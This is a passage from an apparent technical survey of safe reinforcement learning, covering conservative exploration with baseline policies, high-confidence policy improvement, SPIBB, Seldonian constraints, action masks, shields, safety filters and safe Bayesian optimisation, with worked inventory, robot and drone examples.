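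With high probability, CUCRL2 meets the minimum at every step, and its regret grows like √T, as UCRL2's does. The proof assumes that the agent knows the baseline's gain and s, which is reasonable if the baseline has been in use for a long time. It also assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. This assumption is much stronger, because it excludes the states from which the baseline never recovers. It may hold for a warehouse, which can refill its shelves, but the theorem does not apply to a helicopter that can't take off again after a crash.

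The regret bound also depends on the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another, which can be very long. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this dependence. In tasks that restart after each run, the number of baseline runs grows only logarithmically, whereas in a task that never restarts, the number of baseline steps can grow like √T.

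The main experiment used a warehouse that can hold six items. The baseline refilled the stock to four whenever it fell below four, and its gain of 0.565 was close to the optimum of 0.603. Following it forever would lose 0.038 in reward per step, or 2,660 over the 70,000 steps of the experiment. In 100 repetitions, CUCRL2 began by following the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and its own proposals, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It reached this last stage later when the tolerance was smaller.

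CUCRL2 met the minimum throughout at every tolerance tested. UCRL2 often fell below it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when the tolerance was small. On a machine-maintenance task with a tolerance of 0.1%, UCRL2 was below the minimum 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps, and several times every component of the machine failed. On a small grid with a tolerance of 5%, another unconstrained learner was below the minimum for 83% of about the first 300 runs. The conservative versions had no violations on either task. In the inventory experiment, however, CUCRL2 re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data. This improves its estimates, but the regret proof doesn't cover it.

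### When no run may borrow from another

Under a cumulative minimum, good runs can offset bad ones. That may be fine for a website, but a robot can damage itself in a single bad run, however well it walked before. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the policy used in each run to have an average return of at least γ. Surplus return from earlier runs doesn't count toward this minimum, so the agent has to limit the risk within each run.

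In the earlier example, the baseline earns 10 and the trial policy is guaranteed to earn at least 4. If the agent plays the trial policy with probability p, its average is at least 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p. If every run must average at least 9, p can therefore be at most one sixth. When the agent has learned enough to be certain that the trial policy earns at least 7, p can rise to one third, and when it is certain of 9, it no longer needs the baseline.

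Li and colleagues' EpsMix algorithm does this calculation before every run, using pessimistic estimates for both policies, and then randomly picks one policy to follow for the whole run. If there is still so little data that even the baseline's pessimistic estimate is below γ, the agent follows the baseline.

This meets the minimum only on average over the random choice. In one run out of six, the agent follows a policy whose average return may be as low as 4. Li and colleagues' other algorithm, StepMix, takes smaller risks. It considers policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic proposal after that. For a run of three steps, the pessimistic estimates might be:

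| Baseline steps before switching | Pessimistic average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 10 |

Switching is safe after two steps but not after one. StepMix mixes these two policies, which differ only in the second step. At that step, it follows the proposal with probability (9.5 − 9)/(9.5 − 7) = 0.2 and the baseline otherwise. StepMix therefore also relies on a random choice, but the worse outcome still averages at least 7 instead of 4.

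For both algorithms, the main term of the regret is the same as for the best unconstrained learners. When the minimum applies to each run, the constraint adds a term proportional to Δ/κ², where Δ is how far the baseline falls short of the optimum and κ is how far a run may fall short of the baseline. Under a cumulative minimum, the corresponding term is Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)). If κ is much smaller than Δ, halving κ roughly doubles the cumulative term but quadruples the per-run term. Neither term grows with the number of runs, apart from logarithmic factors.

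In randomly generated problems with five states and five actions, both algorithms reached the best policy without violations, and EpsMix was slightly faster. In a similar test, OptPess-LP, an earlier method designed for separate safety costs, kept to the baseline policy throughout, so it committed no violations but found no improvement.

Li and colleagues also cover the case in which the expert has records of acceptable behaviour but no written policy. The agent first learns a baseline from the records, and halving the tolerance requires about four times as many records. Bandit problems can also need a minimum in every round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each chosen action to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's.

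### Replacing a policy on the evidence of past data

Sometimes the agent can't experiment at all. A hospital may have years of records from its current treatment policy and want a better policy, but be unwilling to try anything that the records don't support. The agent then proposes a new policy, and the hospital adopts it only if the records show with high confidence that it meets the required minimum.

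Importance sampling is a common way to judge an untried policy from such records. It gives more weight to the recorded runs that the new policy would make more likely. Suppose the current policy orders five items 20% of the time and the new one would do so 80% of the time. A recorded month with that order then counts four times. The method doesn't require a model of demand, because demand responds to an order in the same way whichever policy placed it. But the weights multiply over a run, so a run with ten such orders counts about a million times. The estimate can therefore depend almost entirely on one or two lucky or unlucky runs.

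In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute a pessimistic estimate of a new policy's average return instead of a single best guess. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas and colleagues use pessimistic estimates to decide whether to change policy. The user picks a minimum average return and a probability δ, and the algorithm has at most probability δ of returning a policy whose average return is below that minimum. If the minimum is the current policy's average return, the algorithm is unlikely to switch to a worse policy.

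The guarantee weakens if the user repeats the procedure. The original paper put the probability of ever accepting a bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5%, the bound after 20 rounds is 100% rather than 10%, so it guarantees nothing. Thomas adds that the corrected bound may be too loose, but someone who expects to update a policy every month should still choose a much smaller δ than someone who will update it once.

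### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

A test that judges the new policy as a whole can reject an otherwise good proposal because of one poorly understood part. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that treats each state and action separately. If an action has fewer than N recorded trials in a given state, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for it. It chooses freely among the other actions, using a model estimated from the data.

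Suppose that at some stock level the baseline orders nothing with probability 0.6, five items with probability 0.3 and ten items with probability 0.1. The records contain 60, 30 and 3 trials of these orders, and the threshold N is 10. Because ten-item orders have only three trials, the new policy must keep their probability at 0.1, and it gives the other 0.9 to whichever of the first two orders looks better. It can't switch to always ordering ten just because all three of those orders happened to sell out. A variant of SPIBB lets the policy lower the 0.1 if ten-item orders look bad, but not raise it.

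Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline. The formula for ζ starts with

4V/(1 − γ) · √((2/N) · log(2SA · 2^S/δ))

and subtracts the improvement that the model predicts. V is the largest possible return, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This guarantee is far too weak for realistic amounts of data. In their test grid, with 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1, setting N to 10 makes this expression about 180 if δ is 5%. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 33 million trials of each action.

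The case for SPIBB therefore rests on its experiments, which are good. On the grid, the baseline had an average return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records, trained policies on each, and measured both the average result and the worst 1%. Ordinary learning from the estimated model improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large sets of records, because it relied on estimates for actions that the baseline had tried only once or twice. The variant of SPIBB, which the proof doesn't cover, stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1%. Thomas and colleagues' approach was nearly as safe but improved the policy less.

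A method that maximised the return in the least favourable plausible model did worst. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of moving to the goal. Pessimism about total return is apparently not enough to make a policy safe. SPIBB avoids this failure by falling back on a policy that already works.

SPIBB's advantage depends on the baseline. When Laroche and colleagues used a poor, nearly random baseline in other test problems, ordinary learning was safer, and SPIBB was too cautious with small sets of records. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of cases. In a simulated helicopter task, a neural-network version improved on its baseline, while the standard algorithm did worse than the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cutoff at N with a gradual one,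 and reports better average results and greater safety than SPIBB in its tests.

### Letting the user define bad behaviour

The requirements described so far make the new policy match the old one's reward, but an expert may care more about some other result. For example, UMass Amherst describes an insulin pump whose controller should improve without making dangerously low blood sugar more frequent. Algorithms that accept such instructions are called "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

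In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy behaves undesirably, and a tolerated probability δ. For the pump, g could be the frequency of low blood sugar under the new controller minus its frequency under the current one. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g(new policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the data that the algorithm happens to receive. If no candidate passes the test, the algorithm should report this instead of returning its best guess.

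The user has to recognise bad behaviour but doesn't need to know which controller settings cause it. This is reasonable because a doctor, for example, can easily count episodes of low blood sugar but can't tell from a controller's parameters how many it will cause. The user can also set several constraints, each with its own δ. If two constraints each have a δ of 5%, the chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 10%, so a user who needs both to hold should combine them into one.

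The constraint still allows individual patients to have low blood sugar. If low blood sugar happens too often under the current controller, the new one may be just as bad. An expert who thinks current practice is unacceptable has to choose a stricter g.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019) presented the framework and reported that its algorithms prevented dangerous behaviour that standard algorithms produced in the same experiments. In 2021, Satija, Thomas and colleagues combined such constraints with SPIBB in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*.

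### Using past data to guide exploration

CUCRL2 needs a model of every transition, which is impractical when states are continuous, such as positions and speeds. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) replaced the model with importance sampling in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. As it explores, their algorithm, COPTIMIST, reweights all its past runs to estimate the return of each policy, including untried ones, and caps the weights so that no single run dominates. Like CUCRL2, it uses optimistic estimates to choose a policy, then runs that policy only if the cumulative minimum would still be met under pessimistic estimates.

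In theory, COPTIMIST meets the minimum with high probability, and the constraint adds only a slowly growing term to its regret. The proof requires all the policies COPTIMIST considers to produce fairly similar runs, because otherwise past runs provide little information about a new policy. In a simulated task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the theoretical confidence margins were so wide that the agent would have needed more than 5,000 runs to learn. Daoudi and colleagues capped the margin at 20, compared with the baseline's average return of 17. The agent then learned almost as well as an unconstrained one and never violated the minimum, but the proof no longer applied.

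For larger problems, the method estimated returns with several neural networks and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. This kept a simulated running robot and a hopping robot above the minimum most of the time. Avoiding violations completely required setting a stricter minimum than the intended one, because the networks tended to overestimate returns.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for limiting how far an agent moves from a safe policy towards an optimised but untested one. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy chooses actions X and Y with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new one with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If β is 2, the cap lowers the new policy's probability for Y from 0.8 to 0.2, and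 after rescaling the agent chooses each action half the time. If β is 8 or more, the agent follows the new policy, and if β is small enough, it follows the safe one.

The user states a tolerated average loss α, such as the share of answers that may contain a false claim. The algorithm starts with the smallest β and raises it in steps. At each step it reweights the recorded data to estimate the loss, adds an allowance for the worst possible next result, and stops before the total exceeds α. Policies whose losses the data understate are the most likely to look safe, so it would be a mistake to pick the boldest policy that looks safe.

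In one test, a small language model designed sequences for problems that imitate those in molecular engineering. Without restrictions, more than 80% of its designs soon broke the rules. Prinster and colleagues' method controlled the share of invalid designs. With tolerances above 60%, it also found slightly better designs than the unrestricted model, probably because it wasted fewer trials on invalid ones.

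The average loss can exceed α by an amount that depends on how much β would change if one data point were different. If losses lie between 0 and 1, α is 0.2 and this sensitivity is 0.05, the average loss can be at most 0.24. The proof assumes that the weights are exact, though the practical version only approximates them, and that situations stay as varied as they were when the safe policy collected its data.

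The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of recorded data, so an unlucky set can lead to a policy that exceeds the tolerated loss. A Seldonian algorithm limits the probability of this, but usually needs more data before it permits any change. The average guarantee is probably good enough for a recommendation system that someone will recalibrate every week, but the Seldonian guarantee seems the better choice for an insulin pump that will run unchanged for years.

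## Rules that forbid individual actions

A new policy can match the old one's return and still include a few actions that no expert would accept. An expert who knows which actions or outcomes are unacceptable can rule them out, and a program then checks every action before the agent carries it out. The allowed-action rule for guaranteed returns used such a check to enforce a minimum return over the whole run. Most of the methods below enforce simpler rules, such as "never hit a wall" or "never order more than ten items".

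### Action masks

An action mask is a function that gives, for each state, the set of actions the agent may take there. The mask must apply both when the agent chooses an action and when it learns from the result. In Q-learning, the agent picks the permitted action with the highest estimated value, and the update takes the maximum over only the permitted next actions.

Suppose the expert forbids orders of more than ten items and every entry of the table starts at 20, as in QuantEcon's lecture. The agent never tries an order of eleven, so that entry stays at 20. If the maximum still included it, the agent would always value every stock level below ten at 20. It would therefore rate an empty warehouse as highly as a stocked one and never reorder after running out.

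Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, prove that repeating the restricted update leads to a single set of values, those of the best policy that uses only permitted actions. They take the list of permitted actions as given, so the proof does not establish whether the list is right.

A neural-network policy usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. To forbid the third, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, giving the other three a probability of one third each. If the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, an update without the mask changes the four scores in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33,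 so the forbidden action's score does not change.

Huang and Ontañón tested masks in a small strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. Most commands in this game are invalid, for example because they address an empty square, and larger maps have a higher share of invalid commands. The table shows average returns over four repetitions. The penalty column gives the best result from four penalty sizes, including zero.

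| Map | Penalty for invalid actions | Mask | Mask in training, removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

With the largest penalty, agents on the smallest map took no invalid actions and earned no reward. Another version used the mask to choose actions but ignored it in the update. On the largest map, that version needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the full mask. Invalid actions in this game are harmless, so the experiment shows how masks affect learning but not how well they prevent damage.

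*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents learn slowly without a mask. In the game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent without a mask first tries it in many places where it does nothing, and each failure makes the agent less likely to choose it again. Because one network computes the probabilities for all states, the action also becomes less likely on staircases that the agent hasn't reached yet. The probability of descending on a staircase started at 1 in 43 and fell below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. Penalties work through the same kind of update, so they can also discourage an action in places where it is right.

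An agent that trains with a mask never learns what the mask excludes. In the game Craftax, such an agent had an average return of 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict which actions are valid. The agent's return was 43.2 when it used these predictions instead of the true mask, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without a mask. The predictor was about 99% accurate, which is enough for a game but not for actions that the expert forbids because they could kill someone.

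### Shields

To write a mask, an expert has to know which actions are unacceptable in each state, but experts often know only which outcomes are unacceptable. A shield derives the permitted actions from a rule about outcomes and a model of the environment. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the construction, which we can apply to the warehouse. Suppose at most two customers come each month, and the shop must never turn customers away two months in a row.

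1. Turn the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of how close the rule is to being broken. Here it has three modes: "clear" if nobody left empty-handed last month, "warned" if somebody did, and "broken" after two such months in a row.
2. Combine the automaton with the model. A state now consists of the stock and the mode, such as (1, clear).
3. Treat the environment as an opponent who chooses the demand in order to break the rule. Mark the broken states as dangerous. Then add every state in which, whatever the agent orders, some demand leads to a dangerous state. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
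4. In each remaining state, permit the orders that no demand can turn into a step to a dangerous state.

Besides the broken states, step 3 finds two dangerous ones, (0, warned) and (1, warned). In either state, if two customers come, at least one leaves with nothing because this month's order arrives too late to help.

If an agent at (1, clear) orders nothing and two customers come, the result is one bad month, which the rule allows. But the next month then starts at (0, warned), where no order can prevent a second bad month. The shield therefore has to block ordering nothing a month before the rule could be broken. With zero or one item in stock, it permits only orders of two or more. Otherwise it permits any order, and the agent can explore freely.

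In larger problems, the dangerous region can include states many steps before the forbidden outcome. The search time is proportional to the size of the model, but the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as a delivery drone's destination when the rule is to avoid buildings. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, but realistic environments may have far more.

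The agent must also never run out of permitted actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally requires that, whatever has happened so far, the agent can continue in a way that complies with the shield against every possible opponent. The warehouse shield meets this condition because ordering two items is always enough.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If three customers can come, an agent that has two items and orders nothing may turn one customer away and start the next month with an empty shelf. If demand has no limit, every state is dangerous and no shield exists. The expert then has to weaken the rule or accept some risk.

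Hidden states cause a similar problem. If the stock count may be one too high, the shield can permit only orders that are safe with either number, which makes it more cautious. An error in the model can also let a run reach a dangerous state, so the designer needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

### Shields that accept some risk

A probabilistic shield permits an action if the agent could then keep the probability of breaking the rule within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. This requires a model with probabilities, and the guarantee is weaker than it may seem.

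Suppose one action has a 4% chance of causing a collision, another has none, and ε is 5%. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could avoid all risk afterwards. An agent that takes it 20 times has a 56% chance of a collision. RAMCP avoided this by dividing the permitted risk among the possible outcomes of each action. Some shielding methods also deduct past risk, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes them as conservative and hard to compute.

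The article demonstrates both kinds of shield with a simulated delivery drone. In one task, a second drone may try to collide with it. A worst-case shield prevented all collisions, and the agent learned the route much faster than without one. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions. In a similar test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the unshielded agent never learned to avoid its pursuer during training.

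In the article's other task, the wind has a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course at each step. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but with a threshold of zero the drone had to fly around a building and received a lower reward. With 3% or 5%, it could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It also learned faster and received a higher reward than an agent with no shield. Tolerating a small risk is therefore well worthwhile for the expert here, provided that the total risk over a whole flight is also acceptable.

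*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a model during training instead of requiring one in advance, and rebuilds the shield as data arrive. To collect those data, the agent may have to take actions that the current shield forbids, which gives up some of the safety the shield was meant to provide.

### Offering a list or overwriting a choice

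A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, which works like a mask, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, including those that can't take a list. But the designer must then decide whether to credit the result to the action the agent chose or the one that replaced it.

Suppose the agent has one item in stock and proposes to order nothing, but the shield orders two instead. If the program credits the result to the proposed action, the entry for "order nothing" will hold the value of ordering two. The agent can still find the best permitted policy if the shield always makes the same replacement, but it never learns that ordering nothing was a bad idea.

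*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action that the shield chose, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises learning from the executed action. This gives the correct value for ordering two, but the entry for "order nothing" then never changes. If that entry started at 20, the agent will always prefer it, and the shield will always order two. Apart from random trials, the agent then never orders ten, even if that is the best choice. The shield can avoid this by replacing a forbidden proposal with the permitted action that the agent ranks highest, which has the same effect as giving the agent a list of permitted actions.

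### Danger zones written by hand

*Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) avoids the model. It defines an action as non-permissible if it can never be part of an optimal policy. Unsafe actions are included, on the assumption that they end the run with the lowest possible reward. The expert lists some of the non-permissible actions for situations that are easy to recognise. For example, when a cart is balancing a pole and the pole has tilted by more than 3 degrees, the shield forbids moving the cart away from the side to which the pole is falling, and moves it towards that side instead.

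With this shield, the agent learned to balance the pole in 200 runs, while an unshielded agent had not finished learning after 500. In a driving simulator, a shield forbade steering outwards when the car was near the edge, and the agent learned to stay in its lane in 40 runs. The gain was smaller in the game FlappyBird, where the agent needed 1,550 runs with a shield and 1,750 without one.

The shield checks only one step ahead, so it can't stop a car that is already going too fast to turn. The pole still fell during early training, although the agent never took a forbidden action. The method assumes that actions have predictable results. A mistake in the expert's list could also exclude the best policy.

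Politowicz and colleagues also tried a shield computed in advance from a logical rule. In the driving task, the agent relied on it as a "crutch" and let the car drift close to the edge of the road. But training with that shield credited results to the actions the agent originally proposed, which they consider one cause of the agent's poor learning. In the pole task, the shield's rule covered only the pole's angle, although a run also failed if the cart moved too far. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against computing shields in advance.

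### The nearest safe action

A list of actions is impractical when an action is a speed or a force, because there are infinitely many. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer to the policy, which changes an unsafe action as little as possible. It relies on a simple prediction of the constrained quantity. For a quantity z that must stay at or above a minimum m, the prediction is

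next z ≈ z + g · a

where a is the action, a list of numbers, and g is a list of the same length that a neural network computes from the current state. Each number in g estimates how strongly one part of the action affects z. If the prediction is below m, the layer replaces a with

a + (m − z − g · a) g / |g|²

Suppose a robot is 0.3 metres from a wall, must stay at least 0.1 metres away, and chooses a new speed every half second. It proposes to move at 1 metre per second towards the wall and 0.6 along it, so a is (1, 0.6) and g is (−0.5, 0). The predicted distance is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 metres, 0.3 metres below the minimum. The correction is 0.3/0.25 × (−0.5, 0) = (−0.6, 0), and the robot moves at (0.4, 0.6). Its speed along the wall stays the same, and its speed towards the wall falls just enough to leave it 0.1 metres away.

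The formula assumes that the agent never has to correct for more than one constraint at a time. In a corner, moving away from one wall could push the robot into the other, though Dalal and colleagues report no trouble with corners in their tasks. The prediction also leaves out changes that occur when the action is zero, so it can't represent a spaceship that drifts towards a wall with its engines off. Dalal and colleagues allow for such momentum by starting the corrections some distance before the real limit.

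They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, and repeated each ten times. Agents with the layer never violated a constraint. Agents that were instead penalized for being near the walls committed many violations at all six distances tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with a safety layer learned to reach the target.

However, the count of zero excludes any violations during preparation. The network learned g from 1,000 runs of random actions per task, and a run ended early if it broke a constraint. A company could use old operating records instead if they are varied enough. In one test, less varied data made the predictions more accurate but the safety layer less effective.

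### Slowing down before the limit

The safety layer lets the robot reach its limit in a single step. A control barrier function makes it slow down first. This is a function h of the state that is zero or more when the state is safe, and the agent may only take actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

For the robot, h can be the distance to the wall minus 0.1 metres. With α at 1 per second, a robot 0.2 metres from the limit may approach it at up to 0.2 metres per second, and one 0.02 metres away at up to 0.02 metres per second. The robot can get arbitrarily close to the limit but can't cross it.

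The guarantee holds only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the condition. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop. h therefore has to subtract the braking distance, much as a shield has to mark dangerous states before the forbidden one. Computers also act in steps rather than continuously. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove that for simple movement this adds an error to the guarantee, and that the error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

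A safety filter is a program that applies such a condition to proposed actions. A filter can prevent the system from finishing its task. If a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar, the filter may remove all of its forward motion and leave it stuck. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, describe these unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and paths that run off without limit. They adjusted the controller and the filter together, which removed some of the resting points in simulated obstacle tasks with simple linear systems.

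### Learners that depend on the filter

Correcting actions also removes information. In the wall example, proposals to approach at 0.5, 1 or 3 metres per second all become 0.4. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The proposals all earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no basis for choosing 0.5 over 3.

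A designer can treat the correction as part of the environment, in which case all proposals that lead to the same action have the same estimated value. The designer can instead make the correction the last step of the policy and differentiate through it, but the derivative is zero in the direction of the wall. In both cases, training does not move the proposal back toward the allowed actions. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same either way. For some common algorithms with random policies, even the updates are identical. For policies that always choose the same action in a state, aliasing (several proposals leading to the same action) did more harm when the correction was part of the policy.

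The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the corrected action. The penalty is then far larger for a proposal of 3 than for one of 0.5. This teaches the agent to propose actions that need less correction. The penalty doesn't have to keep the agent safe, because the filter does that.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a task where a simulated robot must reach a goal without hitting anything. They trained four versions and tested each in 1,000 random layouts.

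| Training (Yang and colleagues) | Success with filter in the test | Success without filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with only a filter did worse than an agent trained with no safety measure at all. Adding the penalty during training corrected most of this problem. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is too small to show that the filter improved the final policy, but the filter prevented violations during training, which the penalty alone did not. The difference was larger when random disturbances affected the robot's movement, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

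Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both measures. The real robot then avoided obstacles without a filter, even when its commands would have steered it into them, and climbed steps 30 centimetres high. The researchers prefer to leave the filter out because noisy sensors make it unreliable on real hardware. But leaving it out raised the failure rate in the simulated task from 1% to about 7%, so it is better to keep the filter on when possible.

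*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same filter in training and in use. The agent learns to avoid plans that the filter would interrupt. If the filter finds no action that it can certify as safe, it switches to a separately learned fallback policy.

### Handing over to a backup policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) introduce SAILR in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. The method compares the risk of the agent's proposed action with the risk of following a backup policy. If the action is too much riskier, the backup policy takes over and guides the system to safety. But in the agent's training data, the run ends at that point with a reward of −1. The agent therefore gets no credit for what the backup policy does, and any standard algorithm can train it to avoid interventions.

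SAILR requires an expert to specify which states are unsafe and to supply a backup policy that is likely to avoid them from the start of a run. This policy doesn't have to earn any reward. SAILR also needs risk estimates that are accurate enough to decide when to intervene, but it doesn't need a model of the environment.

Wagener and colleagues prove two limits for the trained policy when it runs without the backup:

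return lost ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

probability of failure ≤ the backup policy's probability of failure + ε

P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, and ε is how far the agent falls short of the best result on its altered training problem. Later failures count for less, as later rewards do. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can be at most 100. If P is 1%, interventions reduce the return by at most 2. If P is 50%, the limit on this loss is 100, which is no guarantee at all, so an overcautious intervention rule can greatly reduce the return.

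The same ε matters far more for safety than for reward. An ε of 0.1 is a negligible loss of return, but it allows the probability of failure to be ten percentage points higher than the backup policy's. Neural-network training rarely guarantees that ε is small. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard constrained methods, and its final policies performed well without the backup. An expert who needs a firm limit on failures should still keep the backup policy running after training.

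## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be acceptable

To build a mask or a shield, someone has to specify beforehand which actions or outcomes are unacceptable. Many experts can name only one setting that works and the minimum acceptable result, and can't say how far the setting can move before the result falls below that minimum. The agent can then start from the known setting and try others only once its data show them to be acceptable, which enlarges the region known to be acceptable.

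The basic algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their motives was medical treatment, where doctors have to keep patients comfortable while looking for the best settings. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on spinal cord stimulation and film recommendation. The algorithm treats each trial as one choice with one noisy result, as in a bandit problem.

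### A dial with an unknown safe range

Suppose a machine has a dial from 0 to 14, and its output must never fall below 10. The engineer knows that setting 4 is acceptable, and that moving the dial by 1 changes the output by at most 2. This limit on the rate of change is the Lipschitz constant, L. SafeOpt certifies a setting x as acceptable if some setting x′ that it has already certified satisfies

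(lower end of the range at x′) − L × (distance from x′ to x) ≥ minimum

After a few trials at 4, the confidence range for the output there is 14 to 16. The low end is 4 above the minimum, so the dial can move by 4/2 = 2 in either direction. Every setting from 2 to 6 is therefore acceptable, although the agent has tried only one of them. Trials at other settings then extend the region.

| Setting tried | Confidence range for output | Distance the dial can move | Settings certified |
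|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 to 16 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 6 | 12 to 13 | 1 | 5 to 7 |
| 7 | 10.8 to 11.2 | 0.4 | 6.6 to 7.4 |
| 2 | 16 to 18 | 3 | 0 to 5 |

SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two kinds of certified setting. Maximisers are settings that could still be the best. Expanders are settings where a result at the upper end of the range would certify new ones. The agent tries whichever has the widest range. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that this rule is wasteful because it expands the certified region in every direction, even where the data already rule out finding the best setting.

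### Why the agent never crosses a gap

Suppose the output falls below the minimum of 10 between settings 7.5 and 9, then climbs to 19 at setting 14. The agent will find setting 2, with an output of about 17, but it will never find setting 14. Near 7.5 the output is barely above the minimum, so each trial there certifies a smaller step than the last.

As long as every certificate is correct, more data would not get the search across the gap. Any trial that certified setting 9 would also certify every setting closer to the one tried, including setting 8, where the output is only 9. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only the best result reachable under the constraint. An engineer who knows of an acceptable setting on each side of a gap should supply both, because SafeOpt can start from several settings at once.

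*GoSafe* (2021) crosses some gaps by relying on the fact that a robot experiment takes time and can be interrupted. The robot tries a policy outside the certified region, and a backup policy takes over if the robot reaches a state where intervention is needed to prevent a violation. The experiments used a Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. For the machine with the dial, this would work only if a bad setting took a while to lower the output.

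An engineer may not know L either. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops it and certifies a setting if the lower end of that setting's own range is above the minimum. The range comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar results and gives each setting an estimate and an uncertainty. The method still assumes smoothness, but through the choice of model instead of L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that popular versions of SafeOpt work this way. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) also separates the minimums from the performance being maximised, since a drone's controller can follow a path closely on average and still overshoot dangerously.

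### Leaving a way back

The engineer can always turn the dial back, but a rover that drives into a crater may be unable to leave, even if the crater floor is acceptable. An environment is ergodic if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. CUCRL2's guarantee depends on this property. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, although most physical systems lack it.

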